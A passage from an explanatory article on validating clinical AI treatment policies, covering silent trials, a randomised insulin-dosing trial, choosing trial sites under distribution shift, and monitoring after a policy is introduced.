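| Formulation | Review of the context, actions and reward by clinicians and others affected | A policy with the wrong goal, such as early discharge at the expense of survival |
| Identification | Checks of coverage, confounding and missing data | A comparison that the records cannot support |
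| Estimation | Several off-policy estimators, with simple rules for comparison | A policy that has no advantage even on paper |
| Stress testing | Results by subgroup, site, period and definition of reward | A policy whose advantage disappears after a foreseeable change |
| Prospective study | Silent running, then controlled trials | A policy that does not help in daily use, for example because staff ignore it |
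| Monitoring | Outcomes, overrides and data quality after introduction | Continued use of a policy that has stopped working |

Later stages do not replace earlier ones. For instance, a trial with a badly chosen reward could show that a policy shortens hospital stays without showing that it is good for patients. This sequence of stages comes from a narrative review, so it organises existing evidence but does not establish how often policies that pass the early stages later help patients.

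Zhao recommends that external validation vary more than the hospital. Tests should also cover different periods, staffing levels, clinical protocols, data-collection systems, resources and available treatments. Two hospitals that share a protocol and a laboratory may be more alike than a single hospital before and after it changes both. The pneumonia patients with asthma did well because they went straight to intensive care, so a rule learned from them could fail in the same hospital whenever its intensive-care unit is full. An analyst can leave out one period or staffing level at a time, as with hospitals.

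The same concern applies to distributionally robust learning, which prepares a policy for the worst case in a set of possible changes. Zhao warns that this worst case offers "false comfort" if the set excludes the change that actually occurs, and advises basing the set on changes that have been observed or are clinically plausible.

### Silent running

In a silent trial, the policy receives live data at the new hospital and makes recommendations that the treating clinicians do not see. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that this stage has received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluation. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to develop guidelines for such trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

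Silent running can reveal practical failures before they affect anyone, such as creatinine values in the wrong units or laboratory results that arrive after the decision. It also shows how often the policy would choose treatments that local clinicians rarely give. But it is less informative for a treatment policy than for a prediction model, because researchers can compare a model's predictions with what later happens to each patient. If a policy recommends a different treatment from the one clinicians choose for 30 per cent of patients, nobody observes how those patients would have fared under its recommendations.

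At a dosing hospital with g = −1, the learned rule would recommend the high dose for half of the patients, exactly as it did at hospital 1, so the recommendations alone would not reveal the problem. The analyst could find it by running a new off-policy evaluation on the doses and outcomes recorded during the silent trial, if the local doctors had given both doses to patients with similar scores. *AI as an intervention* recommends both silent trials and causal off-policy evaluation in preparation for randomised trials, which are expensive.

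Researchers planned a silent trial of the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy learned from Boston data. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a first stage in two British National Health Service trusts that would compare the policy's recommendations with clinicians' decisions, without showing clinicians the recommendations. In a second stage, clinicians would see the recommendations. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2*, a bedside study, gives a target of 64 patients and a planned completion date of June 2023, but lists the study's status as unknown.

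### A randomised trial at the new site

Randomising patients between the policy and usual care at the new hospital avoids the main weaknesses of off-policy evaluation. The two groups differ only by chance, even in unrecorded factors, and patients in the policy group actually receive the treatments it recommends.

An insulin-dosing system for type 2 diabetes has gone through several of these stages. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* that it first matched senior physicians on retrospective data and then proved feasible in a small trial. They next randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to have their doses set either by the system, with physicians reviewing the doses each morning, or by senior specialists.

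Over five days, patients' blood glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the specialists if the interval excluded a deficit of 6 points, which it did. The physicians accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the system almost unaltered. If they had overridden half of them, the trial would have measured the combined performance of the system and the physicians.

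Ying and colleagues argue that running the trial at several centres supports wider use, but all three hospitals are in Shanghai. The trial also took place in specialist wards and excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. It could not establish safety at each hospital separately, because with about 50 patients per hospital, the margin of error for one hospital would be about 9 points.

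### Choosing where to run a trial

A trial's sites affect how far its results apply, however many patients it enrols. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, derives a limit on the expected squared error when researchers use the average treatment effect from selected sites to predict the effect where the treatment will be used:

expected squared error ≤ L² · (W + η)² + σ²

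Here W is the transport distance between the recorded characteristics of the selected sites and those of the sites where the treatment will be used. L limits how quickly the treatment effect can change with site characteristics, η measures differences in unrecorded characteristics, and σ² is the statistical error of the trial. Enrolling more patients at the same sites reduces only σ².

Suppose a drug's benefit changes by at most 0.5 percentage points for each one-year difference in patients' average age, and nothing else about a hospital affects it. A trial uses two hospitals with average ages of 60 and 65, but the drug will be used in hospitals with average ages of 70 and 75. W is then 10 years, so the trial could be off by as much as 5 points even with unlimited patients. If the trial hospitals had average ages of 65 and 75, W would be 2.5 years and the largest possible error would be 1.25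 points.

Researchers often do not know exactly where a treatment will be used, but they may know how the patients there are likely to differ, for example by being older or poorer. Bouyamourn's method chooses the sites that minimise the largest W over shifts in that direction, up to a stated size. He tested it on data from a class-size experiment in 75 Tennessee schools. The method selected trial schools from a random 40, and he shifted the characteristics of the other 35 towards greater disadvantage. The table gives the average error in test-score points.

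| Shift, in standard deviations | Sites chosen for this shift | Best of four other methods | Random sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 4.15 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 6.11 | 9.12 |

The method had an advantage because Bouyamourn gave it the correct direction of the shift. He notes that further work must test what happens when the direction is wrong. Even with the correct direction, the method's estimates may be inaccurate. In a second simulation, based on a study of small loans in Morocco, he gave more weight to villages with poor market prospects, which changed the loans' average effect on profits from positive to a loss of 723 dirhams. The method's average error was smaller than that of any alternative, but at 2,181 dirhams it was three times the size of the effect.

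Sites that are good for estimating an average effect may also be poor for testing a personalised policy. In the dosing example, the two doses have the same average reward at every hospital, so the average effect at any one site applies to all the others. Testing the marker-score rule requires hospitals where the score may mean something different. Researchers could look for such hospitals by including different laboratories and populations.

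### Monitoring after introduction

A policy that passes a local trial may fail later if patients, equipment or standards of care change. Zhao recommends tracking the policy's actions, outcomes in different patient groups, clinicians' overrides and data quality. A substantial change should lead to a review, withdrawal of the policy or a new prospective test.

A policy is harder to monitor if clinicians follow it for every patient. Suppose the recovery rate falls from 70 to 60 per cent. Patients may have become sicker, or the recommended treatment may have become worse than the alternative. Clinicians cannot tell which from the new records, because no patient received the alternative. Comparing the new records with those from before the policy was introduced would mix the effect of treatment with the effects of everything else that has changed since then.

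Where clinicians consider both treatments reasonable, the hospital can preserve coverage by continuing to randomly assign a small share of patients to the alternative. If 100 of 1,000 similar patients received it, the estimated difference in recovery rates would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The hospital could then detect a large reversal fairly soon, but would need many more patients to detect a small one.
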